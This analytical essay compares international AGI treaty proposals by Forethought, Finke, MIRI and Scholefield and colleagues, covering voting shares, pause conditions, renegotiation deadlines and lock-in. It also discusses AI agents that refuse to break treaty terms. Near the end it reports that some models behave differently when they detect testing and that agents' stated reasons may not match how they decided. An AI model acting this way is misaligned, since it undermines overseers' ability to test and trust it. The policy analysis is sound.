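| Later members and investors, including companies | 23%, sold in stages |

A country in good standing is one that has not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. It would receive a share of the profits and access to some of the project's AI, even if it never joined.

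Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting the principles it follows, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and amending the treaty.

Everyone except the United States would hold 15 + 10 + 23 = 48 percent, short of the 66.7 percent needed for an amendment. The United States could therefore block any change to its own voting share. Enforcing the agreement is also a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself.

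To pass an amendment, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The eight other founders could supply them only if they all agreed, which would bring the total to 67 percent. This apparent check on American power may disappear in practice. Companies can own equity but cannot vote, and the draft does not specify whether the two-thirds rule counts all equity or only the shares that carry votes. The table assumes the rule counts only votes that someone can cast.

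| Situation | Votes available | American share | Can the United States amend the treaty alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all the equity | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Companies hold 10 points | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Companies hold all 23 points, or nobody has bought them yet | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| The same, and countries in good standing have no votes | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The third row could describe the project's first day, before it had sold any of the 23 percent. The United States could then rewrite the treaty alone, including the 2045 deadline. The fourth row is possible because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member.

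Under the main proposal, major decisions need the support of two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the votes. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five other founders, and any four founders could together block a decision. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the requirement for founders' support. Restoring it would stop the United States from changing the terms alone, though the United States could still block changes by others.

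### Shutdown switches and divided weights

Forethought's main proposal also has physical safeguards, in case the United States builds AGI with its partners and then seizes the project. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.

If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part. At least two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The United States could not decrypt the weights alone, but six other founders could do so over its objection.

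These measures address material lock-in more directly than rotating seats or review dates, because they limit what a state can physically do with the technology. They could also give smaller founders some leverage in the later talks. But a founder that shut down the data centres would itself lose the benefits of using them. Dividing the weights would protect a model less well while it was running, since computers normally need the weights in a usable form at that point.

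The draft treaty keeps the equal division of computing power but omits the switches and the encrypted weights. Governments that adopted the text as written would have to add them later by amendment, which the United States could block.

### How Finke rates a fixed time limit

A treaty that limits AI development needs a way to loosen its limits if AI becomes safer. Finke calls this a relaxation condition. He imagines that China and the members of NATO have capped the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, and would raise the cap in steps as each condition was met. He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

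- **Accuracy:** whether the condition shows that the risks have really fallen.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that it has been met.
- **Sovereignty:** whether a government can still leave if its view of AI changes.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
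| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later agreement specifies | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

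It is easy to verify that a fixed time limit has expired, but it can expire whether or not AI has become safer. Developers that expected the restrictions to end could spend the final years preparing to expand rapidly, as critics feared Iran would do with its centrifuges. The deadline would also give companies an obvious moment to lobby governments against renewal.

Finke would rank accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect it to bring large economic gains. Finke does not convert his ratings into numbers, but doing so shows how much the order matters. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and all four criteria have equal weight, the fixed time limit scores 9, more than any other fully rated option. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, the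 fixed limit scores 19 and progress in preparedness scores 23. A government that worries most about ending the limits too early therefore has good reason to want more than a fixed end date.

Preparedness includes research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with its effects, but a treaty would need a precise test of both. It could require a powerful AI system to resist attempts to make it produce harmful answers. Finke describes an experiment in which no paid tester defeated a system on all ten test questions in a combined 3,000 hours. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A system could have met a treaty's safety condition on the first result and failed it on the second.

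Other conditions are open to manipulation. If lifting the limits required an absence of AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. If it required a particular country to join a global AI project, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

### Five years to agree on the next conditions

Finke recommends a fixed term mainly to give governments time to write better conditions. During the first five years they would set up an organisation to propose them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. At the end of the term there would be three possible results:

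1. If the parties accepted the conditions, the agreement would enter its next phase, and they would loosen the limits as the conditions were met.
2. If they could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years.
3. If they also could not agree on an extension, the agreement would end.

Finke's proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its parties first promised to do research, then agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would impose limits from the start because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. Governments would postpone only the decision about how to relax the limits.

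The third result gives a lot of power to any state that wants to resume unrestricted development. All signatories would apparently have to accept the new conditions, so a single state could refuse both the conditions and an extension, then wait for the limits to end. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead if unanimity seemed too difficult. That would help only if the group excluded the state that wanted the limits to end, or could outvote it.

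If talks failed, the leading state could therefore benefit under both Finke's plan and MacAskill's draft treaty. The United States would probably keep its votes under the draft treaty, while under Finke's plan the leader would be free to use its technical advantage. An end date alone is thus a poor safeguard against lock-in when an agreement does more to limit the leading state than to help it.

A state could also leave before the five years were over if extraordinary events justified it, but it would have to give four months' notice. Finke based this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest that anyone has built a very large data centre so far is about four months, so the signatories could respond before the outsider was ready.

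The four-month notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 agreements. A longer period might leave signatories bound while an outsider overtook them, but four months gives the remaining parties little time to persuade a state to stay. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI.

### Why some researchers want limits that do not lapse

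Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which MacAskill's draft treaty starts to require approval. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Article XV makes the agreement "of unlimited duration".

They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. They expect that ensuring a superintelligence shares human aims could take decades, though nobody knows how long. A mistake could also be impossible to correct. If limits last too long, people lose some benefits of AI but can still lift the limits later, whereas nobody can restore them if they end too early and an uncontrollable AI kills everyone.

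Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the main safety problems remain unsolved after five years. If they do, there is a 50 percent chance that governments fail to renew the limits, and if the limits lapse, a 50 percent chance that resumed development causes human extinction. An expiring agreement would then carry a 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 percent risk of extinction through this route. Scher and colleagues consider even this risk unacceptable. Under a permanent agreement, the limits would stay in place if governments failed to agree.

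Permanent limits could also outlast the danger. In this example, there is a 60 percent chance that researchers have solved the safety problems. If governments then have a 50 percent chance of failing to agree to lift the limits, there is a 30 percent chance that unnecessary limits continue. People who think extinction is unlikely, or who expect AI to save many lives, may reasonably consider this too high a risk. The case for permanent limits is much stronger for those who believe that a premature superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

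Better training methods strengthen the case against a simple cap that expires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continued for five years under a cap, developers could do as much with the permitted computing power as they could previously have done with 243 (3⁵) times as much. They could also use far more computing power as soon as the cap ended. The research restrictions aim to prevent these gains from building up. A cap would probably slow some research anyway, but a permanent treaty would still need to lower its threshold as methods improved.

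The paper suggests several conditions for lifting the limits: a record of solving safety problems over several years, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. But Article XV does not tie the end of the agreement to these conditions. The United States and China would decide when to loosen the limits, and either could refuse.

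### The powers of a permanent council

Those two countries would be the first members of the Executive Council, and each would have a veto. They could invite others to join. The council would call a review conference after three years and every three years after that, and every party could attend. But amendments would need only the council's agreement and would bind every party. Other parties could recommend changes, but the council could ignore their recommendations.

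This is a strong form of institutional lock-in. Among the top posts, only the Director-General, who would head the technical staff, would have a limited term, set at four years and renewable once. The paper argues that the agreement needs the United States and China in any case, and that a small council could respond faster as AI changed.

A party could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. It would then have to hand over or disable, under international supervision, its chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). If it later tried to build superintelligence, other parties could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

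These terms are meant to leave states with no attractive alternative to staying in the agreement. They could protect everyone from a state that leaves to race ahead, but they would also trap a smaller country that objected only to American and Chinese control. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative could be worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

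*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a less concentrated council. It was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The draft keeps the unlimited duration and the withdrawal terms but creates a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and ten elected members would serve two-year terms. No member could veto the council's decisions, most of which would need only a majority. But an amendment to the treaty would fail if any party rejected it, so each of the five could block any amendment that would remove its permanent seat.

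### A pause that depends on test results

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would pause individual AI models rather than impose a general halt. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set a threshold for computing power. Developers above it would have to allow inspections of their models, security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its development stopped.

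The recommendations include no end date, review conference or withdrawal clause. Under general treaty law, the treaty would continue by default, and a party would have no clear right to leave. A pause would presumably last until the institutes were convinced that the model was safe enough. Its length would then depend on evidence about that particular model, but Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is still too unreliable to certify that a model is safe.

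The institutes could change the threshold without amending the treaty. The paper also reviews earlier proposals. In one, governments would meet at least once a year to update a threshold, while other researchers suggest updating it every few months. Such updates could keep the limits current but would not change the distribution of power. Under another proposal, which is closer to an interim agreement, governments would first sign a broad convention, then negotiate detailed protocols on a timetable set in that convention.

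The institutes' position could also favour the leading states. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so governments would need to accept one another's results. An American institute would then judge most of the leading American models. The proposal doesn't specify how the institutes would vote or what would happen if they disagreed, so other countries might have no effective way to challenge a lenient decision.

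### Separating the limits from the privileges

| | Forethought draft treaty | Finke | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build AGI jointly | Limit training while governments agree on safety conditions | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe | Pause models that pose an unacceptable risk |
| Duration | Interim, with new terms due five years after AGI or by 2045 | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited | Not specified |
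| Scheduled review | The renegotiation itself | A decision on new conditions after five years | A conference every three years | None, but institutes can revise the threshold |
| Default outcome | Not specified; the interim terms probably continue | The limits end | The limits continue | Not specified; the treaty probably continues |
| Who can block new terms | The United States | Apparently any signatory | The United States or China | Not specified |
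| Withdrawal | No clause | Four months' notice | 12 months' notice and loss of large chip clusters | No clause |

None of the four proposals combines permanent safety limits with an end date for the privileges of the states that run the agreement. Drafters could make the limits permanent but have the council's membership expire every six years, after two review conferences. If the parties could not agree on a new council, the leading states would lose their seats. The technical staff could keep enforcing the existing limits, but nobody could loosen them, so building superintelligence would still be prohibited.

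The United States and China would have to accept this at the founding, and they might refuse to join if they could lose control of the limits on their own companies. The technical staff would also need guaranteed funding, because the council's members pay the regular budget under the agreement by Scher and colleagues. The draft on the book's website comes closest to the combination. It has permanent limits and ten rotating seats, but the other five seats never expire.

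## Whether a scheduled renegotiation could bind the leader in AI

A treaty can set a deadline for its members to agree on new terms, but the leading state still has to accept those terms. The United States did so at Intelsat, where it needed other countries' ground stations and lost little by sharing control. A state that led in AGI might need its partners far less at the deadline than when it signed the treaty, and it would be giving up control of something much more valuable than a satellite network.

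### The commitment problem

A scheduled renegotiation faces what political scientists call a commitment problem. A government can sincerely promise to share power later and still have strong reasons to break the promise when the time comes. If the leader in AI cares only about its own gains, it will honour a renegotiation only if the new terms leave it at least as well off as refusing would, after subtracting the losses from refusal, which could include lost trade, sanctions or the risk of war.

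Suppose a leader holds 52 percent of a joint AI project, the same share as the United States in Forethought's draft treaty, and the new terms would reduce this to 40 percent. Assume for simplicity that its share of the votes is also its share of the benefits. While the project is worth 100, the leader loses 12 by accepting the new terms, so its partners can hold it to the promise if they can make it lose at least 12 by refusing. If the project then produces AGI, it might be worth ten times as much, which would raise the leader's loss from accepting to 120, and the partners might have fewer ways to punish a refusal.

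| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the project | 100 | 1,000 |
| Leader's 40 percent under the new terms | 40 | 400 |
| Leader's 52 percent under the old terms | 52 | 520 |
| Cost that the partners can impose for refusing | 20 | 10 |
| What the leader gets by refusing | 32 | 510 |
| Leader's better choice | Accept 40 percent | Refuse |

The leader would keep its promise to accept 40 percent as long as it loses at least 12 percent of the prize by refusing. After AGI it loses only 1 percent, because the partners' punishment has not kept pace with the prize. If the punishment had also grown tenfold, to 200, refusing would leave the leader with 320, and it would still accept 40 percent. Without that growth, the leader might offer to go down only to 51 percent, which is worth as much to it as refusing, and the talks could end in a new agreement that changed almost nothing.

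The leader could also take over the whole project. It would then have 990 left after the punishment, and the partners would need to impose a punishment of at least 600 to make a 40 percent share equally attractive.

Forethought lists threats that other founders could make to get the United States into a joint project. They could threaten to withhold chips and chip-making machines, stop their citizens from working on American projects, close their markets or, in extreme cases, attack data centres. MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition first to increase their bargaining power. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the founding terms would leave the United States in control of most decisions.

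The renegotiation would require much more of the leader, at a time when several of these threats had weakened. AI that could do almost any job could replace the foreign researchers. Replacing foreign chip factories would take longer, but AI might speed that up too. Forethought points out that a project strong enough to become a world government could still hand power back to other countries, but only if it chose to. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on binding AI agents to treaties, similarly warns that a leader could easily abandon promises to share the benefits of AI as its advantage grew.

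Unlike the leader in this example, a government may keep its promise because courts, voters or officials insist on it, or because it values its reputation. But the government in office at the deadline may have had no part in making the promise, so making a treaty depend on its goodwill is a considerable risk.

### Could AGI make the founding terms permanent?

Institutions usually change in the long run even if their founders resist, because officials die, successors reinterpret the rules and rivals grow stronger. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove these sources of change:

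1. Computers can store a detailed description of an institution's goals, and error correction can keep the copies identical for as long as someone maintains them.
2. The institution can also store the AI systems that first understood those goals. When a new situation arises, it can run them again and ask how the goals apply.
3. AI systems that share the goals can do the institution's work and check one another for drift, so it no longer depends on people who might rebel or change their minds.
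4. If the institution also has overwhelming economic and military power, it can stop rivals and survive disasters.

They conclude that it would be technically feasible for such an institution to pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their conclusion assumes that developers can make AGI reliably pursue the goals they choose, and that one institution, or a group of cooperating powers, becomes dominant.

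Before the 2022 paper appeared, Holden Karnofsky had called lock-in a weak point in his argument that this century could be the most important in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he described his main discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. The paper fills much of that gap, but nobody can yet test whether AI systems would keep pursuing a goal for even a few decades.

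The argument applies to many goals. Founders could use AGI to preserve an American share of 52 percent, but they could also instruct it to hold a new negotiation every 20 years and obey whatever the members agreed. The AI systems would then refuse to serve a government that tried to stay in control after its term. In principle, AGI could therefore solve the commitment problem, although it also makes permanent rule possible.

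The founders would still have to decide who could attend each negotiation, how votes would work and what would happen if the parties failed to agree. Nobody could then change those rules. If only the nine founding countries could vote, for example, the terms might change every 20 years while more than 180 other countries never had a vote. A badly designed duty to renegotiate could therefore be a form of lock-in too.

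The outcome would depend heavily on who controlled the AI's instructions during the interim term. Forethought's draft treaty gives a good example of a constraint, which is that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. But setting such constraints requires two-thirds of the votes, and the United States might hold that many alone before the project had sold its remaining shares.

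### How much could change in five years

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives this length as 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent. For cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter standard of 80 percent success.

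If growth continued at a steady rate, the length of the tasks would multiply as follows during a treaty's term. The faster column uses four months, roughly midway between the two shorter estimates:

| Length of term | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
| One year | 3.6 times | 8 times |
| Two years | 13 times | 64 times |
| Five years | About 640 times | About 33,000 times |

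These figures are not forecasts. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model it had tested by May 2026 had already reached at least 16 hours, so its measurements no longer show clearly whether the trend is continuing. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model that can do a task 640 times as long is not 640 times as useful. But even the slower rate suggests governments could not predict at the founding what they would be sharing five years later.

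The commitment problem depends more on the gap between the leader and its partners than on the general rate of progress. If every country's AI improved equally fast, the partners' bargaining power might change little in five years. If the leader's AI sped up its own research and nobody else could copy the results, the gap could become decisive within months.

MacAskill has become somewhat less worried about the second case. In a footnote to Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he writes that he now thinks it more likely that software advances alone will speed up AI progress only fairly modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead developers to solve the problem of making AI follow their intentions. Both changes made him more hesitant about having an international project at all.

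If his initial worry was right, his draft treaty lets the renegotiation happen too late. It allows up to five years after AGI, and the leader might gain a decisive advantage in the first year or two. A five-year term that began well before AGI would be much safer, since the partners could still withhold things that the leader needed.

### Calendar dates, capability triggers and short terms

A fixed date for renegotiation is hard to dispute, and the leader cannot postpone it by hiding what its AI can do. But drafters have to choose the date years ahead, and they may set it so late that the leader no longer needs its partners, or so early that members reopen the terms before they have learned much.

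A capability trigger starts the talks once AI can do some specified thing, so the treaty's drafters don't have to guess the date. But it is hard to decide when AI has met that condition. Suppose a treaty starts the talks when a model scores 90 percent on a named test. One model might score 60 percent with the testers' standard software and 95 percent with software that its developer designed, so the treaty would need to specify which result counted. Even an undisputed score of 90 percent would not prove that the model was AGI.

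The leader would also have most of the evidence. It could keep its best model unreleased, or test it in ways that made it look weaker. An expert committee would help only if the leader did not choose the committee's members and they could inspect unreleased models.

A missed trigger is worse than a false alarm, because it could delay the talks until the partners have lost their leverage, while a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary conference. It would therefore make sense to let any three members declare that AI had met the condition, and to hold the conference unless two-thirds of the members other than the leader voted against it. The Iran deal's snapback used a similar default to stop a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. The partners might abuse this power to demand better terms, so the treaty could limit them to one declaration a year.

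The trigger should also come before AGI. Forethought's draft requires oversight of members' large training runs, partly to verify that their AI cannot "meaningfully automate AI R&D". The inspectors who check this could also report when the joint project's own AI was close to being able to do so, which would give members time to negotiate before the project's research accelerated.

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a convention where countries would draft treaties on AI before differences in their power become irreversible. Only countries that verifiably paused AI development could send delegates. This would give a leading country a reason to pause, because it would otherwise have no say in rules on matters such as resources in space. But a leader that expected to dominate everyone else could skip the convention and ignore its treaties.

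With short renewable terms, members depend less on predicting the right moment to renegotiate. They could cut the leader's share of the votes by three points in each of four annual talks, instead of cutting it from 52 to 40 percent after five years. A leader that intended to break its promise might reveal this in the first or second year, while its partners could still respond. It could also accept the early cuts and refuse the last one, but by then it would have given up some of its votes.

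However, frequent renegotiation can make a seizure of power more likely. Each round reopens settled questions and gives the strongest member another chance to buy votes, threaten to leave or claim emergency powers during a deadlock. If each round carried a 5 percent risk that one member seizes control, the total risk over 20 years would be about 19 percent with talks every five years and 64 percent with talks every year.

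Each round of annual talks might be less dangerous, because the leader would have had less time to pull ahead. If each round carried a 1 percent risk, the total risk over 20 years would be about 18 percent, roughly the same as with four riskier rounds. Short terms are safer only if each round carries less than about a fifth of the risk of a longer-term round. Drafters could make that more likely by limiting annual talks to small changes in voting shares and keeping the safety limits off the agenda.

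### Sharing control of the computers

The partners need a penalty that grows with the reward for breaking the agreement, and control over the project's computers might provide one. Forethought's main proposal gives every founder access to switches that could shut down the data centres, but MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". He also describes a milder alternative, which he credits to Finnveden, in which each founder could own some of the project's chips and be able to destroy them.

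Suppose the partners own half the chips in the earlier example, and the project's value of 1,000 depends directly on how many chips are working.

| Leader's choice | Partners' response | Leader gets | Partners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 40 percent | None | 400 | 600 |
| Insists on 52 percent | Accept it | 520 | 480 |
| Insists on 52 percent | Destroy their chips | 260 | 240 |
| Takes the whole project | None | 1,000 | 0 |
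| Takes the whole project | Destroy their chips | 500 | 0 |

If the leader expected the partners to destroy their chips, it would accept 40 percent instead of insisting on 52. Carrying out the threat, however, would reduce the partners' benefits from 480 to 240, so the leader might not believe them. The threat is more believable if the leader takes everything, because the partners then have nothing to lose. But the leader would still be better off with 500 than with 400. To deter a takeover in this example, the partners would need to own more than 60 percent of the chips, which the United States would be unlikely to accept. The leader could also buy or build replacements, so destroying chips might delay it for only a few years.

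Forethought uses a simple model to argue that several governments should hold real control. It assumes that each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If one leader could take over the project alone, the risk would be 20 percent, but if four had to cooperate, it would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. The calculation treats the four chances as independent, although the same political movement could win power in several countries. It also requires each government to be physically able to stop the others. If the United States could run the project from its own data centres, the relevant risk would still be 20 percent.

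Dividing the model weights among the founders could make it harder for one country to act alone. MacAskill suggests encrypting them with a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. If each of the nine founders held one share of the key, any six could recover it, while five would learn nothing about it. But once six founders had unlocked the weights for normal use, the country hosting the computers might copy them and never need permission again.

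### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments deploy AI agents that generally obey instructions but refuse to violate a particular treaty. Suppose a treaty provides that the leader's votes above 40 percent lapse on 1 January 2035. If the board then passes an order using the lapsed votes, an agent could respond in the following way:

1. It looks for possible conflicts between the order and the treaty.
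2. It finds the relevant article and considers how to interpret it.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other relevant law or rulings by an arbitration body that the treaty names.
4. It estimates how likely the order is to breach the treaty, and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative.

If agents did most of the project's work, their refusals could greatly reduce its value. In the example with a prize of 1,000, a leader that insisted on 52 percent would regret it if refusals reduced the project's value by more than about 23 percent. Unlike using the partners' chips as a safeguard, relying on the agents would not require any country to give up benefits until the leader broke the rules. The article suggests that the agents could make promises to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable. They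 might also reduce the need for intrusive inspections, which governments often reject because inspectors could learn their secrets.

This would work much better for a precise rule than for a vague one. An agent can tell that certain votes have lapsed, but it may struggle to decide whether a government is negotiating "in good faith", a standard non-nuclear states have found hard to enforce under the NPT. The drafters would also need to cover every relevant agent, or the leader could give the forbidden task to another government department.

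Current AI is not reliable enough for this role. The article reports that AI-written submissions to a 2025 international law competition received average to superior scores, some of them nearly perfect, but judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to identify customary international law but did not follow that method, relying on sources such as non-profit organisations' reports instead of evidence of what states do and consider legally binding. An agent's explanation might therefore look sound even if it had reached its decision in another way. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

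The most serious objection is that the leader would probably train and run the agents, so even if they became excellent lawyers, it could secretly replace them with agents that obeyed only its own government. Other members would have to keep verifying which agents it was using, which brings back much of the need for inspections. The article also leaves open how such treaties should deal with withdrawal. If the leader could lawfully leave on three months' notice, its agents might help it do so.

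### Separate defaults for safety and power

Drafters could write the treaty so that, if members miss the renegotiation deadline, the safety limits continue but the leader's share falls from 52 to 40 percent.

The leader would then have to break the treaty openly to keep its extra votes, since stalling would no longer work. An open breach would give its partners a clearer reason to impose sanctions and make its own officials more likely to object. Treaty-following agents would also have a definite rule to apply. All of this would increase what the leader loses by refusing, though perhaps not to the 120 that the partners need in the earlier example.

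Some safety limits could easily continue without a functioning board. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement describes one such limit, which would bar parties from developing superintelligence or allowing anyone within their jurisdiction to work towards it. Parties would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce this ban on states outside the agreement, but would not have to enforce it on those states themselves. MIRI modelled this article on the NPT's promise not to spread nuclear weapons.

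Other limits are harder to separate from the power to govern. A cap on computing power becomes weaker as training methods improve, so someone has to keep lowering it, and whoever does so also decides who may build which AI. If the board's authority lapsed, the technical staff could lower the cap using a formula in the treaty, but they might be unable to respond to a breakthrough that the treaty's drafters did not anticipate.

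A better default for the partners also gives them a reason to let the talks fail. If the leader's share of the votes would fall to 40 percent without a deal, they have little reason to offer it 45, even if experience has shown that 45 would work better. The default would largely decide the result in advance, which defeats much of the purpose of waiting to learn more. A leader that foresaw this might refuse to sign, or demand a larger share at the founding. Separate defaults would still prevent a leader from using the danger of unrestricted AI development to keep its votes.

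### Several developers instead of one project

The partners would have a better outside option if they kept a capable advanced AI project of their own, because they could then leave a joint one without losing access to the technology. Forethought mentions an "Airbus for AGI", after the company that France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom set up partly to avoid an American monopoly on large aircraft, and which now has most of that market.

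Forethought's main proposal would prevent this by banning members from training frontier models outside the joint project. The monopoly is meant to reduce racing, so that developers can slow down or pause for a few months when AI becomes dangerous. Competing projects would have reason to cut corners on safety, because a cautious one could fall behind. One might still pull far ahead, and the others would then have taken the risks of a race without preventing a monopoly. MacAskill prefers a joint project for these reasons, though his more recent doubts about a rapid acceleration weaken the case for it.

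Competition between private companies would help other countries much less than competition between countries would. Several American companies could check one another's market power, but all of them would be subject to the American government. Forethought expects a government to intervene if a private company is about to build AGI, and fears that the government would then hastily set up a national project. Other countries would have no shares in that project and no date for renegotiating its terms.
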